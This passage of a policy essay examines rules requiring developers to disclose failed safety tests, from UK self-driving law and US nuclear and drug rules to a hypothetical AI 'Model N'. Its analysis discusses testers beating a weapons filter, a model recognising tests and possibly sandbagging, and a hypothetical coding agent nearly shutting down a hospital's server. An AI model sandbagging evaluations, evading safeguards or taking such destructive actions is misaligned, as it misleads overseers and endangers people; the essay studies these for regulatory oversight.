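All three offences carry a maximum sentence of five years in prison, a fine, or both. The Law Commissions had compared the basic offences to those in medicines law, which carry two years, but left the penalty to the government. Section 20 of the Act sets a two-year maximum for a company's failure to answer an information notice, whether or not the answer matters for safety.

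### What section 24 leaves unpunished

The second and third offences apply only where a regulatory requirement or an information notice already obliges the company to provide the information. If no regulation requires night-time test results and no official has asked for them, the company can leave them out without committing the second offence, and an engineer who deletes them at that stage doesn't commit the third.

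The Law Commissions had recommended a wider offence. Under their "Offence A", a company applying for authorisation would have committed a crime if it failed to provide information relevant to evaluating the vehicle's safety, even if no other rule required that information. This would have been a true duty of candour, at least at the time of the application. The version in the Act is easier to obey because a company can look up what it must disclose, but the offence covers only information on the list of requirements.

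The Act gives ministers two ways to add failed tests to that list. They can make regulations requiring companies to collect and share information, and they can prescribe what applications must contain. A regulation requiring applicants to submit the results of every safety test, including voided ones, would bring the night-time failures under section 24.

The other route, an information notice, looks much less useful before a car's first authorisation. The Act lets the Secretary of State send a notice to a "regulated body", whereas section 24 refers to a person who "is, or is seeking to become" one. This difference suggests that a first-time applicant can't receive a notice, in which case the applicant's duty to volunteer bad results would depend entirely on the regulations.

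The ban on misleading information fills part of the gap. An authorisation must specify the places and circumstances in which the car can drive itself safely, so a company that wants approval for night driving has to persuade the Secretary of State that the car is safe at night. It could hardly do that without making some claim that the two failures would make misleading. In general, an applicant that has to argue for safety can leave out less without misleading the regulator than one that only fills in a form. The ban does not fill the gap for hazards outside the argument, such as a weakness that appears only in a car wash.

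#### After authorisation

A company may also discover a problem once its cars are on the road. Some respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation wanted a continuing duty to report safety information as it came to light. The Law Commissions rejected this because they thought it would be hard to say when a suspicion had become knowledge that the company should disclose, and they worried that regulators would receive a stream of unstructured information.

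They preferred periodic questions from the regulator, some specific and some general, such as "are you aware of any other safety concerns with your vehicles?" A general question like this takes little effort to ask, and a company that knew about the night-time failures would have to answer falsely to hide them, even if the regulator had never thought about night driving.

This is less certain to work under the Act. An information notice must "specify" the information the company must provide, and a company might argue that "any other safety concerns" does not specify anything. Ministers could avoid this argument by making an annual declaration of known safety concerns a condition of authorisation.

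The commissions also considered the opposite tactic of burying a crucial test in thousands of pages. Insurance law requires businesses to present information to insurers in a reasonably clear and accessible way, and three quarters of those who answered the question supported a similar duty here. The commissions decided against a criminal offence because, after a crash, it would be too easy to say that the company should have highlighted that one problem among hundreds. They expected the regulator to reject a badly organised application and ask for another.

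### Deaths, managers and signatories

Section 25 creates the aggravated offence. The prosecution must show that the company committed a section 24 offence and that proper disclosure would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident. It must also show that a self-driving vehicle was then involved in an incident of that kind that killed or seriously injured someone. It doesn't have to show that disclosure would have prevented the death or injury.

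Whether the aggravated offence applies depends on what counts as the same "kind" of incident. The Law Commissions discussed a company that had suppressed the two night-time failures. If the car later struck a tree at night because of the same sensor problem, killing the people inside, the offence should apply, even though neither test involved a tree. It shouldn't apply if the car killed someone in daylight, even if the regulator would have refused authorisation had it seen the results, and so kept the car off the road.

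A defence applies if the original offence no longer significantly affected the risk by the time of the crash. A company that had by then replaced the faulty sensors in every car could presumably use it.

Two developers, Mobileye and Five AI, objected that such an offence punishes bad luck, because two companies can hide the same result and only the one whose car crashes faces 14 years in prison. The commissions accepted that the outcome may be a matter of chance but thought the public would expect the charge to reflect a death. They also argued that without the offence, prosecutors would come under pressure to use manslaughter law, whose boundaries are far less certain. I expect the offence to deter less than a 14-year sentence suggests, because the people who decide what goes into an application will usually think a crash is unlikely.

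A company can't go to prison, so the prison terms matter only if individuals are liable. Section 26 of the Act covers the "nominated individual", someone who has agreed to be responsible for the information the company provides. If the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, so does this person, unless he or she proves due diligence. The company's own defence doesn't protect the individual, so a company could escape conviction because it had good systems while the nominated individual was convicted for failing to use them. Companies have to nominate someone only if ministers require it by regulation.

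Section 27 covers senior managers who consent to the offence or connive in it, including by deliberately looking away. Following the Law Commissions' advice, the Act defines senior managers by their influence over decisions. This can include a technical lead who would fall outside an older test based on directors and company officers. Junior staff who merely go along with a cover-up are not liable, because the commissions thought it too harsh to prosecute people who stay quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

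Of the 73 respondents who answered the commissions' question about the scheme as a whole, 49 agreed with it and only one, the developer Oxbotica, disagreed outright. The commissions shared the industry's worry that very harsh penalties might encourage managers to hide wrongdoing.

### Not yet in force

None of this appears to bind anyone yet. At the end of May 2026, the official text still marked all of Part 1, which includes sections 24 to 27, as "prospective", meaning not in force. In July, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) listed the parts of the Act that had taken effect, chiefly the permit scheme for automated taxis and buses, and said much of the rest still needed further regulations. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and consultation on the draft ran until September.

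The government hopes to have the regulations ready by the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. Simmons & Simmons expected the first passenger services under a pilot scheme before the end of 2026. The section 24 offences would not apply when those services start, although permit conditions and ordinary fraud law still could.

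### Defence contracts

Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence standard discussed earlier, requires contractors to disclose counter-evidence without being asked. If Model M were military equipment, the contractor would have to ensure that a reader could trace the second team's result from the safety case report, even if no official had heard of that result.

The weak point is enforcement. A contractor that leaves something out has broken a promise to its customer, who may badly want the equipment and be reluctant to look for reasons to reject it. The contractor also decides what counts as counter-evidence, so a team that blames a bad result on a botched experiment may never record it as counter-evidence.

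### Nuclear licences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.9(a) requires companies that hold or are applying for a nuclear plant licence to provide information that is "complete and accurate in all material respects". A company that reports a pump's successful tests and omits a failed one has provided incomplete information. The same standard applies to records the company must keep, so an accurate summary of falsified records doesn't comply.

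The requirement that information be "complete" is less useful if the company has provided nothing about the pump. The second paragraph covers that case. Even if the commission hasn't asked, a company must notify it within two working days of identifying information with "a significant implication for public health and safety", unless another rule already requires the company to report the information.

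This is the continuing duty that the Law Commissions thought unworkable, mainly because it is hard to say when suspicion becomes knowledge. The US rule settles that point, since a company breaks the second paragraph only if it has itself identified the information as significant and then fails to report it. But this also gives a company a reason not to finish the analysis, because an engineer who writes "this could be serious" in an email brings the company closer to having to report than one who writes "let's look at this next month".

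### Drugs and medical devices

US drug law lists in detail what a company must disclose when it applies to sell a new drug. Under 21 CFR 314.50, the company must describe and analyse each controlled clinical study relevant to the proposed use. It must also summarise all available safety information and include any other relevant data it has received "from any source, foreign or domestic", such as unpublished papers and studies of other uses of the drug. These requirements cover unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

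Two items on the list leave the company unusually little discretion. It must submit the individual case report form for every patient who died during a study or dropped out because of an adverse event, even if no one blames the drug or the patient was taking a placebo. It must also submit the protocol and a short account of the results for controlled studies that it never analysed in detail, for instance because it stopped them early. Abandoning a relevant trial therefore doesn't allow the company to leave it out of the application.

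The company must send a safety update four months after applying, so bad news that arrives during the review also reaches the regulator.

Many medical devices go through a lighter process, in which the maker notifies the regulator and argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The list of required contents in 21 CFR 807.87 is much shorter, but it includes a statement that the submitter believes, to the best of his or her knowledge, that the data are truthful and accurate and that "no material fact has been omitted". Someone who signs this after knowingly leaving out a material failed test has made a false statement, which is easier to prosecute than a failure to disclose.

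But the statement covers only what the submitter knows, so a company could give the form to someone in regulatory affairs who has never spoken to the test laboratory. The nominated individual under the British Act has less protection, because ignorance is a defence only with proof of diligence.

### Must the applicant volunteer a failed test?

The table applies each rule to a failed test that is material and that no official has specifically asked about.

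| Rule | Must the applicant volunteer it? | Main way to avoid disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act, section 24 (not yet in force) | Only if a regulation requires it, or if leaving it out makes something else misleading | No regulation covers the test |
| Law Commissions' Offence A (never enacted) | Yes, when applying | The company discovers the problem after authorisation |
| Defence Standard 00-56 | Yes, under the contract | The contractor doesn't class the result as counter-evidence |
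| 10 CFR 50.9 | Yes, if it belongs with information already provided or the company has identified it as significant for safety | The company never decides whether it is significant |
| 21 CFR 314.50 (drugs) | Yes, through the required contents of the application | The company argues that the result is irrelevant to the drug's safety or effectiveness |
| 21 CFR 807.87 (devices) | Yes, if the submitter knows of it | The submitter doesn't know |

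The drug rule and section 24 both depend on a list of required information, but their results differ because the drug list is already written and very broad. British ministers could write an equally broad list for self-driving cars. Writing one for AI models would be harder. A clinical trial takes months and involves a protocol, a budget and patients, so it is easy to tell whether one took place. The second team could have run Model M through 50 hacking tasks in an afternoon, and a rule that covered "each study" would have to specify whether that run counted as a study.

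## Which hazards and failed tests belong in a submission?

Suppose a large developer is about to release Model N, and its staff know of eight things that might weaken the safety case:

1. Early checkpoint: a version of the model saved partway through training scored 64% on a 100-question test of virology troubleshooting, above the company's danger threshold of 60%. The final model scored 52%.
2. Patched filter: testers got past the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons in 3 of 40 attempts. Engineers patched it, and 40 more attempts all failed.
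3. Void run: the company voided one run of a hacking test because a software fault had cut off some of the model's tools.
4. Dissent: an outside evaluator thinks the company's tests were too gentle and the model is more dangerous than its scores suggest.
5. Untested hazard: an engineer warned that many copies of the model could carry out a cyberattack together. Nobody tested this.
6. Test recognition: in some transcripts, the model wrote that its task looked like a test.
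7. Near miss: an employee stopped the model, which was working as a coding agent inside the company, just before it shut down a server that a hospital relied on.
8. Cancelled test: the company planned to study whether untrained people do better at laboratory work with the model's help, then dropped the study.

All eight belong in the submission because each could change how much a reader trusts some claim in the safety case. The void run and the cancelled test may need only a sentence or two. The law often requires less disclosure than this.

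The EU code's best-known wording covers "all results" of evaluations relevant to understanding systemic risks. In the full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the same measure opens with a broader requirement that signatories describe the results of their risk analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them", which can include information other than test results.

In California, a developer has to include a finding only if it belongs in the required summary of assessments or if the developer's other statements would mislead without it. The "reasonable observer" test in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies only to self-driving vehicles, so the last column of the table supposes that Parliament had applied the same test to AI models and that regulations required developers to hand over everything it covers.

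| Finding | EU code | California | British test, if it covered AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Yes | Only if the summary would otherwise mislead | Yes |
| Patched filter | Yes | Probably, if the developer relies on the filter | Yes |
| Void run | Yes, if the score is still informative | Rarely | Depends on the score and the fault |
| Dissent | Yes, if it affected the decision or is in a report the developer may share | Probably, if the developer mentions the evaluator | Yes |
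| Untested hazard | Probably | No, unless the developer claims to have covered everything | Yes, if the hazard is credible |
| Test recognition | Yes | Probably, if the developer relies on the affected tests | Yes |
| Near miss | Probably | Not as an incident | Yes |
| Cancelled test | Arguable | Only if the developer had promised the test or implies that it took place | Depends on why the developer cancelled it |

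### The early checkpoint

The regulator needs to know why the score fell, even though the developer will want to report only the 52% because nobody outside the company will ever use the checkpoint. The score could have fallen for at least three reasons.

One explanation is chance. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap of 12 points or more on 100 questions would still turn up about 10% of the time (treating the two runs as independent). Another is that later training taught the model to refuse questions about viruses, and the test marked refusals as wrong answers. In that case the final model may still be able to answer everything the checkpoint could, and someone who gets past the refusals could use that ability. The only reassuring explanation is that the final model really is worse at virology.

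The EU code requires signatories to compare scores across model versions, and its glossary defines "the model" to include versions with few or no safeguards. A lawyer could fairly argue that a company can't sensibly report on every routine checkpoint, since it may save hundreds. That argument is much weaker for a checkpoint that crossed the company's own danger threshold.

California law is more lenient. A court might well accept "Model N scored 52%, below our threshold", because it is a true statement about the model on sale. "Our tests found no sign of dangerous virology skills" would be much harder to defend.

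#### Testing with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report how a model performs before and after they add safeguards. The "pre-mitigation" version should answer every request it can. If such a version of Model N's final model scored 63%, its low published score would come from refusals, and the safety case would depend on how hard the refusals are to get around. If it scored 52%, the developer could more safely argue that the model lacks the skill.

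Bowen and colleagues tested the idea on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

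OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% on the questions. A regulator would need both results to tell the three models apart. The sample of 39 requests is small, and Bowen and colleagues call the results an illustration, not a safety assessment.

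They also consider the objection that if a safety case needs only one convincing argument, a company that has shown its model can't help with weapons needn't test refusals as well. They reply that the company will need working safeguards for its next, more capable model. Feakins and colleagues reject the premise as a caricature of British defence practice, where work on a safety case continues until the system goes out of service. The objection doesn't affect disclosure, because a company that needs only one good argument still isn't entitled to leave out evidence against it.

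### The patched filter

After the patch, the developer could truthfully write that the filter "blocked every attack in our final test". But 40 attempts is not many. If the filter's true failure rate is p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 40 attempts is (1 − p)^40. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

The 40 attempts after the patch produced no failures, which at 95% confidence rules out only failure rates above about 7%. The observed rate before the patch was 3 in 40, or 7.5%.

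The two results together don't establish that the patch worked, either. If it did nothing, the chance that all three failures would fall in the first 40 of the 80 attempts is 40/80 × 39/79 × 38/78, or about 12%. That is some evidence for the patch, but not much to base a release on. If the true rate is still 7%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once.

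The regulator therefore needs both results and a description of the patch. If it saw only the 0 in 40, it wouldn't know that the filter had ever failed, and the 3 in 40 alone would probably make the filter look worse than it is. It also needs to know which attacks the testers used the second time. If they repeated the three that engineers had just patched the filter to block, the clean result is weak evidence that it blocks new ones. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

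The EU code fairly clearly covers failures that the company has since fixed, because signatories testing their safeguards must take into account how far these "are or have been circumvented". California's law leaves more room for dispute. The developer would say that its sentence accurately described the final test of the product on sale. The state would say that readers took the sentence as evidence that attacks rarely work, and that the developer knew of three that had worked. The state's argument would be stronger if the developer had also called the filter "robust".

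### The void run and the cancelled test

The void run's importance depends on whether the fault raised or lowered the score. Losing its tools would make Model N worse at hacking, so a score above the danger threshold is still strong evidence that the model is dangerous, and the fault is a poor reason to ignore the run. If the model scored badly, the run shows almost nothing and a clean rerun can replace it. If the fault had instead leaked the answers to the model, a high score would be meaningless.

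The EU code requires companies to give their testers enough engineering support to find and fix bugs that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". A developer that discards a high score because of such a bug is artificially lowering the estimate itself. In California, the developer could usually leave the run out of a summary, unless the score contradicted a statement in it.

A good disclosure would take two or three sentences to give the score, describe the fault and state whether the company decided to void the run before anyone had seen the score.

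If the cancelled laboratory study produced no results, the words "all results" don't cover it. The phrase "any information relevant to understanding" might, because a regulator that knew of the study would see that a gap remained. The company's lawyers would be right that nobody could list every idea testers raise in a meeting and then drop, but the company could list a study that had a protocol, a budget and a start date. Disclosing that study matters more if the safety case has nothing else on whether the model helps beginners.

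The reason for cancelling a study also matters. If the company ran out of time, there is a gap in the evidence. If it stopped because the first few participants did alarmingly well, it has results that the EU code would require it to report. In California, the first thing to check is whether the company's published framework promised the study. If it did, the company couldn't claim to have followed the framework without making a false statement.

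### The dissent

The EU's Model Report must include outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows. An objection made by phone or email may not count as a "report", but the signatory must also describe "whether and how" evaluators' input informed its decision to release the model. A company that released Model N over an evaluator's objection could hardly describe this honestly without mentioning the objection.

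California's law requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), but it doesn't expressly require their conclusions. The developer could write that "an independent evaluator tested Model N for three weeks" without saying what the evaluator concluded. The statement would be true, but it would mislead the many readers who assumed that the evaluator was satisfied.

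A reasonable observer would want to know about the dissent, unless the evaluator had made an obvious mistake. The developer may explain in the submission why it disagrees.

### The untested hazard

The engineer's warning about many copies of the model working together never led to an assessment, so the developer has nothing about it to include in the summary California requires. The developer only has to avoid suggesting that it looked at every way the model could help an attacker.

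The EU code goes further. Signatories must work out scenarios for each systemic risk, describe the results of modelling them, and explain their assumptions about how people will use the model. If a developer assumed that an attacker would run one copy at a time, the Model Report should say so, and a reader could then ask what would happen with a thousand copies. The developer might argue that this scenario was too far-fetched to include, which would be easier if it had recorded its reasons at the time.

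Safety engineers in other industries would record a hazard whether or not anyone had tested it. According to Feakins and colleagues, companies identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and document them formally, and the safety case is based on that work.

### Signs that the model recognised a test

This finding deserves more attention than most because it casts doubt on the other results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Model N's 52% in virology would then be less reassuring, as would its good behaviour in any test.

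The EU code lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated among the sources of systemic risk, and it requires testing methods that minimise sandbagging. Its definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Model N arguably doesn't meet that definition, since it detected the evaluation but nobody has shown that it underperformed. The disclosure rule clearly covers the transcripts either way, because it applies to information relevant to understanding the results and doesn't depend on deception.

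The developer should report how many transcripts contain such remarks and whether the model acted differently in them. That comparison is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In California, a developer that wrote "Model N behaved safely throughout testing" without mentioning the remarks would probably mislead readers if the remarks were common, but probably not if they appeared in one transcript in a thousand.

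### The near miss

Under the EU code, the episode with the hospital's server is a near miss if it "could have" become a serious incident, which might depend on whether the hospital had a backup. Signatories must take near misses into account when they identify and estimate risks, so this one is plausibly relevant to understanding the results. But the code does not list near misses as a separate item in the first Model Report, and a company could argue that it had considered the episode and found that it changed nothing.

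California's legislature appears to have deliberately excluded most near misses from its definition of a critical safety incident. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm. A near miss could still appear in the developer's regular summary of risks from internal use, but only if the developer had treated it as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

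The incident still belongs in the submission. Nobody designed the situation to provoke Model N, so the model's behaviour can't have resulted from recognising a test, as its behaviour in the tests might have. The incident also shows what Model N did with real access to real systems.

### What the STREAM standard adds

Much of this disagreement comes from general words like "relevant" and "misleading", and a checklist leaves less to argue about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is voluntary and grades only how well a company reports its tests, so a report could get full marks even if the model is alarming or a test is badly designed.

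Several of its criteria bear on Model N:

- The company must state which versions of the model it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. A full account would include the early checkpoint.
- It must describe attempts to get past the safeguards, and for full credit how rigorous they were.
- It must give a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. STREAM covers question-and-answer tests and not attacks on filters, but the same rule applied to the 0 in 40 would put the 7% on the page.
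- It must report results under major variations in the test conditions, such as different tools, or state that it tried none. This would have exposed the 22 hacking tasks that Model M solved with a debugging tool.
- It must state whether notable disagreements arose, and say so explicitly if there were none. In an invented example of good reporting, three of eight safety staff dispute the conclusion and an outside panel backs the majority by two votes to one.

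A company could still leave out the void run. STREAM requires it to report the number of runs "included for the statistics reported", which it can do accurately without mentioning a run it excluded. No criterion specifically requires a list of cancelled tests or near misses, either. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their requirements apply only "where applicable", and that outsiders often can't tell when a company has ignored one. Readers using the checklist will rarely notice that a whole test is missing, though they can easily see when a result lacks a confidence interval.

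#### How well model reports meet it

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the public reports for three models released in spring 2025. They chose companies that already reported in unusual detail. Even so, OpenAI's report on o3 met at most 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts include criteria met only in part.

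There were seven of the criteria that no report met, even partially. The missing items included sample questions, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

The choice of test version can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had shown no progress, probably because it was too easy to separate the two models. Readers of OpenAI's report had no warning that the choice of version might matter. This was hardly concealment, because OpenAI had stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended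 method only after the report came out.

The grades should be treated with some caution because all three graders helped to write STREAM, although they asked the companies to comment before finalising the results. The reports also came out before the standard, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reporting with the EU code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities. According to the paper, Anthropic reported results for some weapons tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a success counted if any of five attempts worked. Reporting several attempts therefore has precedent, which weakens the excuse that Model M's second test was invalid because it allowed ten.

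### Trade secrets, dangerous detail and leaks

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. The methods that get the best performance out of a model may be valuable to competitors. A precise account of the three attacks that beat Model N's filter would help people develop others. A sample question from a weapons test might name a pathogen or a laboratory step. Bowen and colleagues note that even building a version of a model without safeguards can add a security risk, since someone might steal it.

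Most of these are reasons not to tell the public, and the regulator can receive a different version. Under the EU code, the AI Office already gets the Model Report, while the public gets at most a summary. Bowen and colleagues suggest that where publication is risky, companies should give full methods and results to a government AI safety institute, which would write a summary for the public. At a minimum, the company would publish whether the model had crossed each danger threshold. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company withhold sensitive details from its public report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

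For Model N, the public could read that testers beat the filter in 3 of 40 attempts before a patch and in 0 of 40 after it. An attacker would learn very little from those numbers. The regulator would also get the attacks and a description of the patch.

Leaks are a harder problem, because an office that holds unredacted reports from most of the leading developers is an obvious target for hackers and spies. The office would probably also hold working attacks. Five random samples from the first filter test would include at least one successful attack about a third of the time, and the code separately requires developers to submit any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. Model N's engineers have patched the filter, but the same attacks might work on another company's.

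California's law exempts internal-use summaries from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff who need to see them. These rules keep the summaries from journalists and competitors, but they won't stop a hacker. A better precaution is to let officials learn that an attack succeeded without keeping its exact wording. The EU code requires "access" to the Model Report, if necessary through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. This may let officials read the most dangerous transcripts without storing copies.

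The two-version approach also has a drawback, because outsiders catch mistakes that a regulator might miss. SecureBio's work showed the progress from o1 to o3, and Reed and colleagues could criticise three companies' reports only because the companies had published them. Public versions should therefore keep as much detail about methods as safety allows.

The approach also works only if the regulator receives the fuller version. In California, the transparency report is a public document, and the developer doesn't routinely send the state an unredacted copy. If Model N's developer redacted the filter's three failures on security grounds, the state would know at most that something was missing and would have to ask for it.

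## Why would a developer withhold a weakness?

Model N's developer might leave out the three attacks that beat its filter because they make the model look less safe. But two economists argued in 1981 that a seller should gain nothing by leaving out bad news. If the reader assumes the worst whenever a seller is silent, silence hurts the seller as much as the bad news would.

### Why silence should not pay

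Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing but can't lie. If a box has no label, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller may as well give the true number.

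Suppose developers run a safety test that gives scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is safest and all scores are equally common. If the regulator assumes every silent developer has the average score of 5, then developers with scores above 5 will disclose them. Those still silent now average 2.5, so the ones above 2.5 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

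In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a similar result for what he called a persuasion game, in which someone with a stake in a decision supplies information to the person making it. He suggested that such games could model regulatory decisions as well as sales.

The argument depends on several strong assumptions: developers can't lie, making or checking a disclosure costs nothing, and the regulator knows that the developer has a result, draws the worst conclusion from silence and acts on it. Milgrom acknowledged that his version in effect lets the reader verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no regulator of frontier AI can do.

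The assumption that the reader will act on a suspicion is also doubtful. A buyer who suspects an empty box can refuse to pay, but California doesn't license AI models, so an official who suspects a hidden failure can't delay the release. The developer therefore loses much less by staying silent than the apple seller does.

A developer may also withhold a weakness because its audiences want different things. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses how uncertainty about an audience's preferences can make a firm keep quiet. For instance, a high score on a hacking test would worry a regulator but might attract customers who want a model to test their own defences.

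### When the regulator can't tell whether a test exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information even when doing so wouldn't hurt the business. In his model, outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and look like one with nothing to report.

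A simple model shows how much a developer can hide. Suppose a test gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and every score is equally likely. With probability q, no test exists. The developer wants the regulator's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

1. Call the regulator's estimate for a silent developer t. A developer with a score above t gains by disclosing it, and one with a score below t gains by hiding it.
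2. A silent developer may have no test. This has probability q, and its model would have scored 1/2 on average.
3. Or it may have a score below t. This has probability (1 − q)t, and the average score is t/2.
4. If the regulator reasons correctly, t is the average over both groups:

   t = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

5. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives t² = q(1 − t)².
6. Taking square roots gives t = √q(1 − t), so t = √q/(1 + √q).

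The developer hides every result below t. The last column of the table gives the share of silent developers that are hiding something, 1 − √q.

| Chance that no test exists (q) | Developer hides scores below | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

As q, the share of developers with no test, approaches zero, unravelling returns, but slowly. Even if only 1 developer in 100 has no test, 1 in 10 stays silent, because developers with the worst 9% of results also withhold them.

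The regulator's estimate for silent developers is right on average, because it accounts for some of them hiding bad scores. But it can't tell which ones are, so it assigns every silent developer the same score, which is 0.24 when q is 0.1. That is too high for a developer hiding a 0.05 and too low for one that never ran the test, whose model would have scored 0.5 on average.

The value of q varies by test. If the law or the developer's own framework requires a test, q is close to zero and the regulator will notice a missing result. For a test nobody required, such as the second team's run of Model M with a debugging tool, q might be above one half, and the developer can hide many bad results without attracting suspicion.

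The calculation assumes that a developer benefits from every increase in apparent safety. If the regulator checked only whether a score was above a fixed threshold, a developer just below it might have as much reason to hide its result as one with the lowest score.

### Reporting one run out of five

A developer can also report a real result and leave out the other runs. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Before seeing any results, the regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

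If the developer runs the test once and the model passes, the probability that it is safe is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

Now suppose the developer runs the test five times and reports only that the model passed. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least once. An unsafe one fails all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it passes at least once with probability 0.67. A regulator that knew about the practice would calculate

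0.99999 / (0.99999 + 0.67232) ≈ 60%.

If the regulator doesn't know that the developer ran the test repeatedly, it will still believe the model is 82% likely to be safe. With 20 runs, even an unsafe model would pass at least once about 99% of the time, so the reported pass would be almost worthless as evidence of safety.

Suppose the five runs actually produced one pass and four failures. For a safe model, the probability of this is 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or 0.00045. For an unsafe model it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 0.4096. Full disclosure would therefore give

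0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.4096) ≈ 0.1%.

If a developer runs a test five times and reports only the one pass, the regulator can be 82% confident that the model is safe, when the four failures would have made it almost certain that the model is dangerous. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the same fault affected all five, the four failures would count for less. AI developers can report selectively with little effort because they can often repeat a test in hours.

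Long documents can have the same effect even when the developer has run each test only once. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a few of the seller's facts, the seller can do best by reporting the most favourable ones. The buyer in his model knows how many facts there are, so he can assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. But an official who reads the executive summary of a safety case may not know how many tests the developer ran.

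Developers may also prefer tests whose results reveal little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2018) that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. "Model N scored below our danger threshold" is a pass/fail result. If the threshold is 60%, a regulator can't tell from it whether the model scored 20% or 59%.

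### Why run the test at all?

Requiring developers to disclose every test result can discourage them from testing. Suppose a regulator values a safe model at 1 and an unsafe one at 0. A developer's model is equally likely to be either, and the developer doesn't know which. If it tests the model and must disclose the result, the regulator's valuation is equally likely to be 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. The regulator would value an untested model at 0.5 anyway, so the developer would pay for the test and, on average, gain nothing.

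Testing is more attractive if the developer may hide a bad result. Suppose the regulator thinks half of all developers have tested. Following the two-outcome version in Georgiadis' lecture notes, *Module 13*, it would then value a silent developer's model at 1/3. A developer that tests gets a valuation of 1 half the time and 1/3 otherwise, for an average of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for one that doesn't test.

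Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, used similar reasoning to reach a paradoxical conclusion: a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. When sellers may stay silent, a cheap test can only help them, so buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result. Unravelling then leads sellers to disclose their results. A disclosure law removes this pressure because buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested.

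That result depends on buyers being sure that a silent seller has tested. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assumed that testing costs differ between firms and that outsiders can't see them, so some firms with bad results can stay silent and pass for firms that never tested. Mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal more of what they know, but they learn less, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

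One argument for voluntary disclosure is that it reveals more good news, so consumers buy more of the products that turn out to be safe. This seems a weak reason to let frontier developers stay silent, because the regulator mainly needs the bad news. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. On that view, some of the tests that mandatory disclosure would discourage are not worth running.

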